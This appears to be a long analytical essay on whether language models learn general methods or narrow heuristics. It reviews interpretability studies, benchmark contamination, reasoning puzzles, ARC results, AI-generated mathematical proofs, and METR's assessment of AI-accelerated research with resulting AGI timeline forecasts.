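A March 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers traced features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable properties such as "ends in 9". One path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a table of one-digit sums and finds that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, so a model's explanation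 of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

This looks like the arithmetic in the smaller models, but the researchers also found the "6 plus 9" feature in texts with no visible sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, because each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

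The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3 in a line of code, it computed 9, suppressed 9 as an output and went on to compute 27. Its table of one-digit sums consists of memorised rules, but the model reuses the table wherever it needs a sum, much as a programmer reuses a subroutine. Researchers do not yet know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. Anthropic also cautions that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

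### A game board inside a network

LeCun doubts that predicting text can produce a proper world model. The best-known evidence that predicting sequences can produce at least a simple one comes from the board game Othello, in which players capture lines of discs by enclosing them. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a network with 25 million weights, on lists of random legal moves. They gave it no board and no rules, yet more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

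Researchers tested whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board by using probes, simple programs that learn to read a fact from a network's activity. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that the simplest probes misread the squares more than 20% of the time when they looked for black and white discs. The probes became over 99% accurate when they looked instead for "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, a change that came from the work behind Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Editing the activity that the probes read also changed which moves the network predicted, so the network uses this internal board to predict moves.

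*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, published by jylin04, JackS and colleagues in July 2024, reported that the network seemed to work out the state of the board by applying many independent local rules. One rule is that if someone has just played on square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers usually correct it. Some neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns, and neurons in three of the network's eight layers detect about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is a useful clue because corners are almost never legal early in a game.

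Othello-GPT therefore has both an internal representation of the board and a bag of heuristics that computes it. Finding either heuristics or a world model in a larger model would not rule out the other.

It is also unclear whether so many local rules fall short of being an algorithm. One reader of the report noted that an ordinary program for finding legal moves makes a long series of local checks. If a network made all the checks at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. The reader suggested that the rules count as an algorithm if a short description can generate them all. Another reader pointed out that the obvious method updates the board move by move, up to 60 times, which a network with eight layers cannot do. The rules may be close to the best method available to such a network.

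Simple rules don't describe the whole network either. Singh and colleagues found short rules that describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They then disabled neurons tied to a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, moves made legal by that pattern were about ten times as likely to fall below 1% of their original probability as moves made legal by a different one. But less than 8% of the moves made legal by that pattern fell that far, so the network must have other ways of recognising legal moves.

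### Maps and orbits

A network can choose legal moves in a game while knowing little about the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

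A better test is whether a network treats two sequences that lead to the same situation alike. Researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activity in 91% of cases. Someone with a mental map of Manhattan would find another way after an unexpected turn. But when the researchers replaced 1% of the network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

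A network trained on random walks through the city did far better. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns, although the map they reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets. Similarly, a network trained on artificial Othello games coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games did not. What a network learns about the world evidently depends on whether its training data show what happens in unusual situations. Reinforcement learning may help language models with this, because it makes them recover from their own mistakes, but these experiments did not test that.

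Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, scoring only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is old by now, and the same test on current models would be more informative.

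Planetary orbits allow a harder test, because physicists know the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, it should have been able to predict the forces after a little more training.

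The network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, three of which did not involve distance. They concluded that the network behaved as if it had learned heuristics for each task.

This result is strong evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a deeper theory, but weaker evidence that networks cannot find one. The training rewarded this network only for predicting positions, and Kepler predicted orbits very well without a law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with a different design did recover Newton's law from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows this up by studying inductive biases, the kinds of pattern a network tends to learn when several would fit its data. Chatbots, in any case, are trained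 on many texts that discuss Newton's law, so the experiment is better evidence about whether such models could discover a law than about whether they can use a known one. Whether they could discover one is close to TsviBT's question about originating ideas.

### Left, right, above and below

There is also some evidence that an ordinary language model represents spatial relations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights on sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Probes could read the spatial relation from the model's activity almost perfectly. In a simplified version of that activity, the directions for "left" and "right" were nearly opposite, and adding the directions for "above" and "right" gave almost exactly the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". The paper also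 reports that pushing the activity along one of these directions influenced what the model wrote.

However, the sentences named the relations, so the probes may have detected the meanings of words rather than a picture of the scene. In the model's full activity, the combined directions were also off by about 67 degrees on average, so the neat geometry is only part of what the model represents. A more convincing test would tell a model that the cup is above the table and the book is below the table, then check whether its activity encodes the unstated fact that the cup is above the book. The study also covers only stationary objects, whereas a full world model would represent how the scene changes when someone moves the table.

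### One step in a longer computation

Most of these networks are small, and several were trained without any ordinary text. The arithmetic studies also test only models that must answer in a single step. Current systems usually write out many steps before answering a hard question, so their overall method can be general even if each step relies on memorised rules, as in column addition.

Each column in the addition of two numbers has only 200 possible cases, made up of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. If a model had memorised them all, an interpretability study of a single column would find only a lookup table, because the general part of the method is how the model moves from one column to the next. Nikankin and colleagues' results therefore leave open whether a model that writes out its reasoning follows a general procedure.

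Such a procedure could still be unreliable, because small error rates compound over many steps, as they do for agents. A model that gets each column right 99% of the time will add two forty-digit numbers correctly only about 67% of the time. A sceptic who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model was using a collection of heuristics, when it was making occasional errors in carrying out a sound method.

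The pattern of errors can help distinguish slips from rules that fit only familiar problems. Slips make accuracy decline smoothly as problems get longer, at a rate predictable from the error rate per step. Rules that fit only familiar problems should produce a sharp drop once problems are longer than those in training. Unusual cases such as 99,999 + 1, where the carry runs through every column, are also informative.

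Stronger evidence would come from examining the model's internals. If the model has a general procedure, the same components should handle carrying in every column, and disabling them should make it worse at all sums that need a carry. A short description of the method should also predict the model's answers to new problems, including its mistakes. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole method, including rare cases. None of the studies of large language models described here verifies a whole method in this way.

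Researchers could also measure how many more neurons a model uses as it learns to solve a wider range of problems. If it needs many more to extend its addition from three-digit to six-digit numbers, it is probably adding rules, but if it uses the same neurons for both, it is probably reusing a method.

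## Whether models can solve problems unlike their training data

Another way to test whether a model has learned a general method or a large stock of rules is to give it problems unlike any in its training data, where narrow rules should fail. Such problems are hard to identify, because outsiders rarely know exactly what a company's models were trained on, and a problem that looks new may closely resemble something among trillions of tokens. The results also date quickly. Most of the failures that sceptics cite come from models of 2024 and 2025, and later models have passed several of the same tests.

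### When the training data contains the test

Companies collect much of their training text from the web, where people post test questions along with the answers. When this test material ends up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can repeat an answer without being able to solve the problem. Deleting exact copies of the questions helps only partly, because a translated or lightly reworded question helps the model nearly as much.

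Researchers can detect contamination by writing a new test of the same difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, so they had probably memorised some of the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so contamination did not explain their high scores.

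Another approach is to keep the questions private. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in 2024, consists of 350 original problems by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). But in December 2024, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had exclusive access to almost all the questions. Epoch AI later apologised. OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained on the questions, but outsiders had to trust its word that it hadn't.

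First Proof, a set of ten research problems from early 2026, better protects against the risk that a model saw the answers in training. The people who set the problems had solved them but never published the answers, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. OpenAI's first attempts were not a clean test, because its staff broke the rules by prompting the model along the way.

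Unsolved problems are the safest test because the training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found, although it may contain all the ideas needed for one.

### Reworded questions

If a model has learned a method, changing the names and numbers in a problem should not affect its accuracy. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K questions into templates and generated many versions of each. Models' scores varied from version to version and usually fell when the numbers changed.

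The researchers then gave models math problems containing a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the remark is that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

A rule such as "subtract the number that comes with a word like *smaller*" would produce this mistake. But school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a pupil might also assume that every number matters. The experiment is good evidence that models relied on habits from familiar problems, but weaker evidence that they had no method at all.

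### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple researchers also produced the study that sceptics have cited most, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust precisely. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method stays the same.

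The study covered reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared some of them with versions that answered without reasoning first. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

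That last finding struck Bouchard most, who asked whether a system that gains nothing from the algorithm is really intelligent. A less damaging explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm, which appears in countless programming textbooks, and slipped somewhere while carrying it out. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of finishing is then:

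| Discs | Moves | 99.9% per move | 99.5% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.6% |

The number of moves grows so fast that a small, steady error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse. But these errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

Lawsen (2025) raised other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Listing every move for the largest towers would exceed the models' output limits. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the tower instead of a list of moves, models wrote one that worked for fifteen discs.

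The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but the one about length explains only part of the result. A Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, but one with ten takes 1,023, which fit easily within the output limit, and the models were already failing at about that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in eleven moves, although it could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took 31. Neither length nor occasional slips explain that difference. The river-crossing puzzle is probably much rarer in training data, so this comparison supports the sceptics better than the collapse in accuracy on larger puzzles does.

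Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a tower of twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They handled each move separately and chose it by a vote among several model attempts. People designed this division of labour, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could have devised it. But it does show that the collapse was not a fixed limit on systems built from such models.

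### ARC puzzles

Each puzzle in the first two ARC tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, such as a scattered shape and its mirror image. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, so training on web text should be little help. Language models did very badly on them for years.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
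| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (first reasoning models, spring 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26% (leading models, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The July scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder attributes much of the progress on the first two tests to the software around the models.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. An agent has to discover what its moves do, work out what counts as winning, and carry what it learns into harder levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the games were designed without language or outside knowledge and that people could solve all of them in tests. The score depends on whether an agent finishes and how few actions it needs.

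In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their attempts and described the common failures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one, a model correctly saw the effect of a single move but misunderstood how the game worked. This resembles the orbit experiment, in which a network predicted each position well without finding the law behind it. Models also abandoned correct guesses and held on to wrong ones.

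By late July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Astra's lower score came from a test harness that, according to ARC Prize, carried forward only the notes the model selected. Memory therefore accounted for much of the remaining gap.

In 2025, a footnote to Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* suggested a similar test. It proposed having a model play a video game it had never seen, perhaps a new release, as a task it was sure to fail. ARC-AGI-3 games are far simpler than commercial ones, but they are unfamiliar video games, and a model now plays them more efficiently than most people do.

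A sceptic can still point to the first column of the table. Each new ARC test brought scores back down to nearly zero, which fits Bouchard's suspicion that developers fix one weakness at a time. But the third test lasted about six months, compared with about five years for the first, which was released in 2019. Scores on the next unfamiliar kind of test, on the day it comes out, will be more informative than further gains on these three. If models have become better at handling new situations in general, those first scores should be well above zero.

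### From known answers to open problems

Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. They reached about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. The problems are original, so no model can look up the answers unless it has had access to the test.

The format is a more serious limitation. A program checks only the model's final answer. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argued that questions with short answers require different skills from questions that require proofs, which make up most of what mathematicians write. A solver can sometimes guess the right number from a pattern without knowing why it is right. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

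Before the breakthroughs of 2026, one mathematician said on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* that models' ideas for deep open problems were almost always nonsense. Then in May, according to Williams, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August OpenAI published ten more proofs, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

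That omission matters because a company that tries enough problems will find some that happen to suit its model. OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October, did include the number of problems tried. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the release contained 722 papers on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That is a success rate of about 9% on problems where professional mathematicians had got stuck.

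By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with complete proofs in Lean. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching many cases. Most proved or refuted a general statement by argument, which is harder to do by brute force.

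One paper gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from 1965, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the new method replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to a power extremely close to 1. For a million data points, this reduces the formula's value by less than one part in a billion, and Aaronson does not expect anyone to use the algorithm soon. The result is still hard to dismiss as evidence of novelty, because the model could not have copied an improvement that nobody had found in sixty years.

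TsviBT's stricter test is whether a model invents concepts as well as combining existing ones. The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who is Aaronson's wife and had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, wrote in a message on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026) that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that its construction was unlike those specialists had used. She suspected that a more natural proof exists. So the model introduced a new mathematical object, but perhaps not one that mathematicians will want to keep. This does not yet meet TsviBT's standard, which requires many concepts as interesting as the ones humans invent.

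In late November two companies solved the same famous problem on one day. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities one can calculate from a square grid of numbers, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no comparably fast method exists for permanents. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November. OpenAI released its own later that day, as Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that, for an *n* × *n* grid, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

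exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c* above zero. Since *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* log *n*), this eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough.

### What was new in the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better case for judging originality than OpenAI's September solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, because the person involved in the Riemann proof has described who did what. The Navier-Stokes problem concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on a rival solution, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours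 about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and the company denied all allegations.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which it equals zero. They determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is off by at most roughly √*x*, or about 100 million when *x* = 10¹⁶.

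Earlier AI results that year made gradual progress toward a proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. One of OpenAI's October papers showed that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the line, which limits the error for 10¹⁶ to roughly 100 trillion. Leech and colleagues considered this result unprecedented in importance but not very original, because it mainly made two existing methods work together.

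In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge traces the new proof to an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. He constructed a function with a zero repeated many times at each point he wanted to count. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, counting repeats, so there can't be many points. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 with a tenfold zero at each point can have at most ten such points.

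The obstacle to using Stepanov's method on the original problem was that repeated zeros involve derivatives, which whole numbers don't have in the usual sense. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. They chained many of these lifts together, each taking the place of one repetition of a zero.

Alpöge chose the direction. He thought of combining two techniques from a simpler setting and found a similar situation in which they might work on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example is Claude's proposal to use a chain of length √*X* for a sum over primes and their powers up to *X*, which means a thousand links for a sum up to a million.

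His timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November. The proof therefore appears to build on another company's AI work as well as on Alpöge's ideas. Williams recalls that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said proving the hypothesis would almost certainly require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Using theta lifts in place of repeated zeros looks like such a connection. It is reasonable to credit Claude with only part of that idea.

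Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That early naming also answers the worry that companies publicise whichever problems turn out to suit AI.

### The test from October 2025

In October 2025 Bouchard agreed that new proofs from a model would count as a novel idea, and gave the example prompt "Read the mathematics literature and come up with some new proofs based on that." The test is useful because Bouchard set it before anyone knew the outcome.

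The Riemann proof doesn't clearly pass the test, since a gifted mathematician steered the work. The October release fits it much better. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the release's results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that each took an average of about three hours of ordinary computation.

The results meet the test that Bouchard set a year earlier, though two details leave some room for argument. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the results, so nobody outside the company can see how much the prompts helped with the others. People also chose the problems, whereas Bouchard's wording could mean that the model should find its own. But the question in that exchange was whether models could connect ideas from the literature themselves or only find papers for mathematicians to connect.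 A model that receives an open problem and returns a proof has done what Bouchard asked. The results with complete Lean proofs would be more than enough on their own.

It tested for novelty, though, not AGI. Another forum reader observed that it is consistent to expect real mathematical insight from AI soon and AGI in more than twenty years. Toddlers constantly handle situations that have no predefined right answer, and a sceptic on the forum said that an AI that behaved like a toddler or a cat would be better evidence that AGI was near.

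### Where no program can mark the answer

The 2026 results come overwhelmingly from problems with checkable answers, which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on. Williams suggests that models may eventually solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

There are signs of this gap even within mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that anyone will learn from it. Moshkovitz said the Unique Games paper was so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI, and that its citations were often irrelevant. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that nobody yet knows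 why the theorem is true (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Models have turned out to be much better at finding proofs, which a program can check, than at explaining them.

Judging which ideas are worth pursuing is another skill that no program can grade. Researchers could test it by showing a model pairs of research proposals, asking it to choose the better one in each pair, and comparing its choices with experts'. The test would need many pairs, because with only about a hundred, luck can shift a score by up to about ten percentage points in either direction. Experts would also disagree on some pairs, so developers have no reliable answer key to train models on.

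The closest evidence comes from METR's November tests, in which models did badly at designing evaluations and at scoring philosophical arguments.

Sceptics who once said that models can't produce new ideas can still argue that models can't tell which ideas are worthwhile without a program to evaluate them. This claim fits the evidence so far, but it is narrower than the original and rests on only a few small tests.

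### Novelty and data efficiency

A model could need far more training data than a person and still produce something new. Someone who took a thousand years to learn mathematics and then proved the Riemann hypothesis would still have produced something new. The mathematical results therefore count against the claim that models only repeat their training data, but not against the claim that they learn far more slowly than people.

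Data efficiency covers both learning within a task and gaining broad competence. GPT-6 Astra learns well within the small games of ARC-AGI-3. For broad competence, developers train large models on trillions of tokens, tens of thousands of times as much as the 100 million words a child might hear or read by adolescence. The 2026 results don't change that ratio. The BabyLM experiments and the dispute over continual learning are relevant to this gap.

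The ratio matters less where text is plentiful or a system can generate its own practice material, as it can with proofs, and more in work that leaves few records. A model that passed TsviBT's test of matching current models with 1/300 of the data, and also proved new theorems, would resolve both objections.

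## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A system that learns slowly and judges ideas badly could still bring AGI closer if it were good enough at the everyday work of AI research. Much of that work is programming, and many of its results are numbers that a program can check, so it suits the way language models are already trained. If this specialised skill is enough to automate the research, general systems could follow soon even if sceptics are right that today's models are not general.

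People such as TsviBT and Byrnes, who think AGI needs ideas that no one has found yet, have less reason to worry about faster research of this kind. In their view, it brings AGI closer only if it helps someone find those ideas, and TsviBT thought automating routine work would at most roughly double the pace of that search.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they saw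 scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and then. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

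That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

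Better training methods are another possible cause. In April, Epoch AI attributed a general acceleration in AI progress to reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first reasoning model a year before Anthropic's acceleration began, so the arrival of such models alone does not explain that acceleration well.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

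Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), grants that the public models' scores alone are also consistent with a single jump, Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models' scores makes a lasting change of pace more likely.

The assessment mostly describes AI helping people do research. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though employees described "signs of life". The measured gains are on well-specified tasks, where sceptics already accept that models are improving quickly, so they don't show that models are becoming more general at twice the old rate.

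### From a doubling to a date

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The arithmetic works if one divides the doubling into two factors that multiply together:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 from AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

Crediting AI with 80% of the added pace instead would make the figure 1.8, so how the speed-up is divided matters little. The size of the overall speed-up matters much more. With the same 80% share, an overall speed-up of 1.3 implies only 1.23 from AI, and an overall speed-up of 3 implies 2.4.

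A 1.7x speed-up was far more than most forecasters had expected. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. A 1.7x speed-up puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

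The group used several methods to estimate from this when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. One depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
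| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from the same company. The earliest date also comes from a model whose predictions had just proved wrong. The group kept only the model's fastest simulations, which almost guarantees an early date, and if the model misdescribes how AI speeds up research, those simulations may be wrong about what happens next. When the group also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. The group reached no strong conclusion about why its model had been wrong.

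METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the group's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. It influenced others too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel, who in December 2025 expected AGI to take a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Extrapolating uplift

Before METR's assessment, the group had already been looking for something better to extrapolate than time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. If that quantity doubles at a steady rate, the wait is:

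months needed = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028.

The choice of target matters less here than in the dispute over time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast by less than four months. There is less agreement on the current uplift. A METR experiment found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic employees gave an average estimate of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by a year, to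 about May 2029.

The doubling time also relies on surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one model, Mythos Preview, was unusually good, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same factor, but the true doubling time is longer if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows.

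After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Within three months, all three thought the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so a lot now depends on whether METR's estimate is right.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

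OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish the work researchers give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In October, agents working without any help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed. Some of the gain may therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate.

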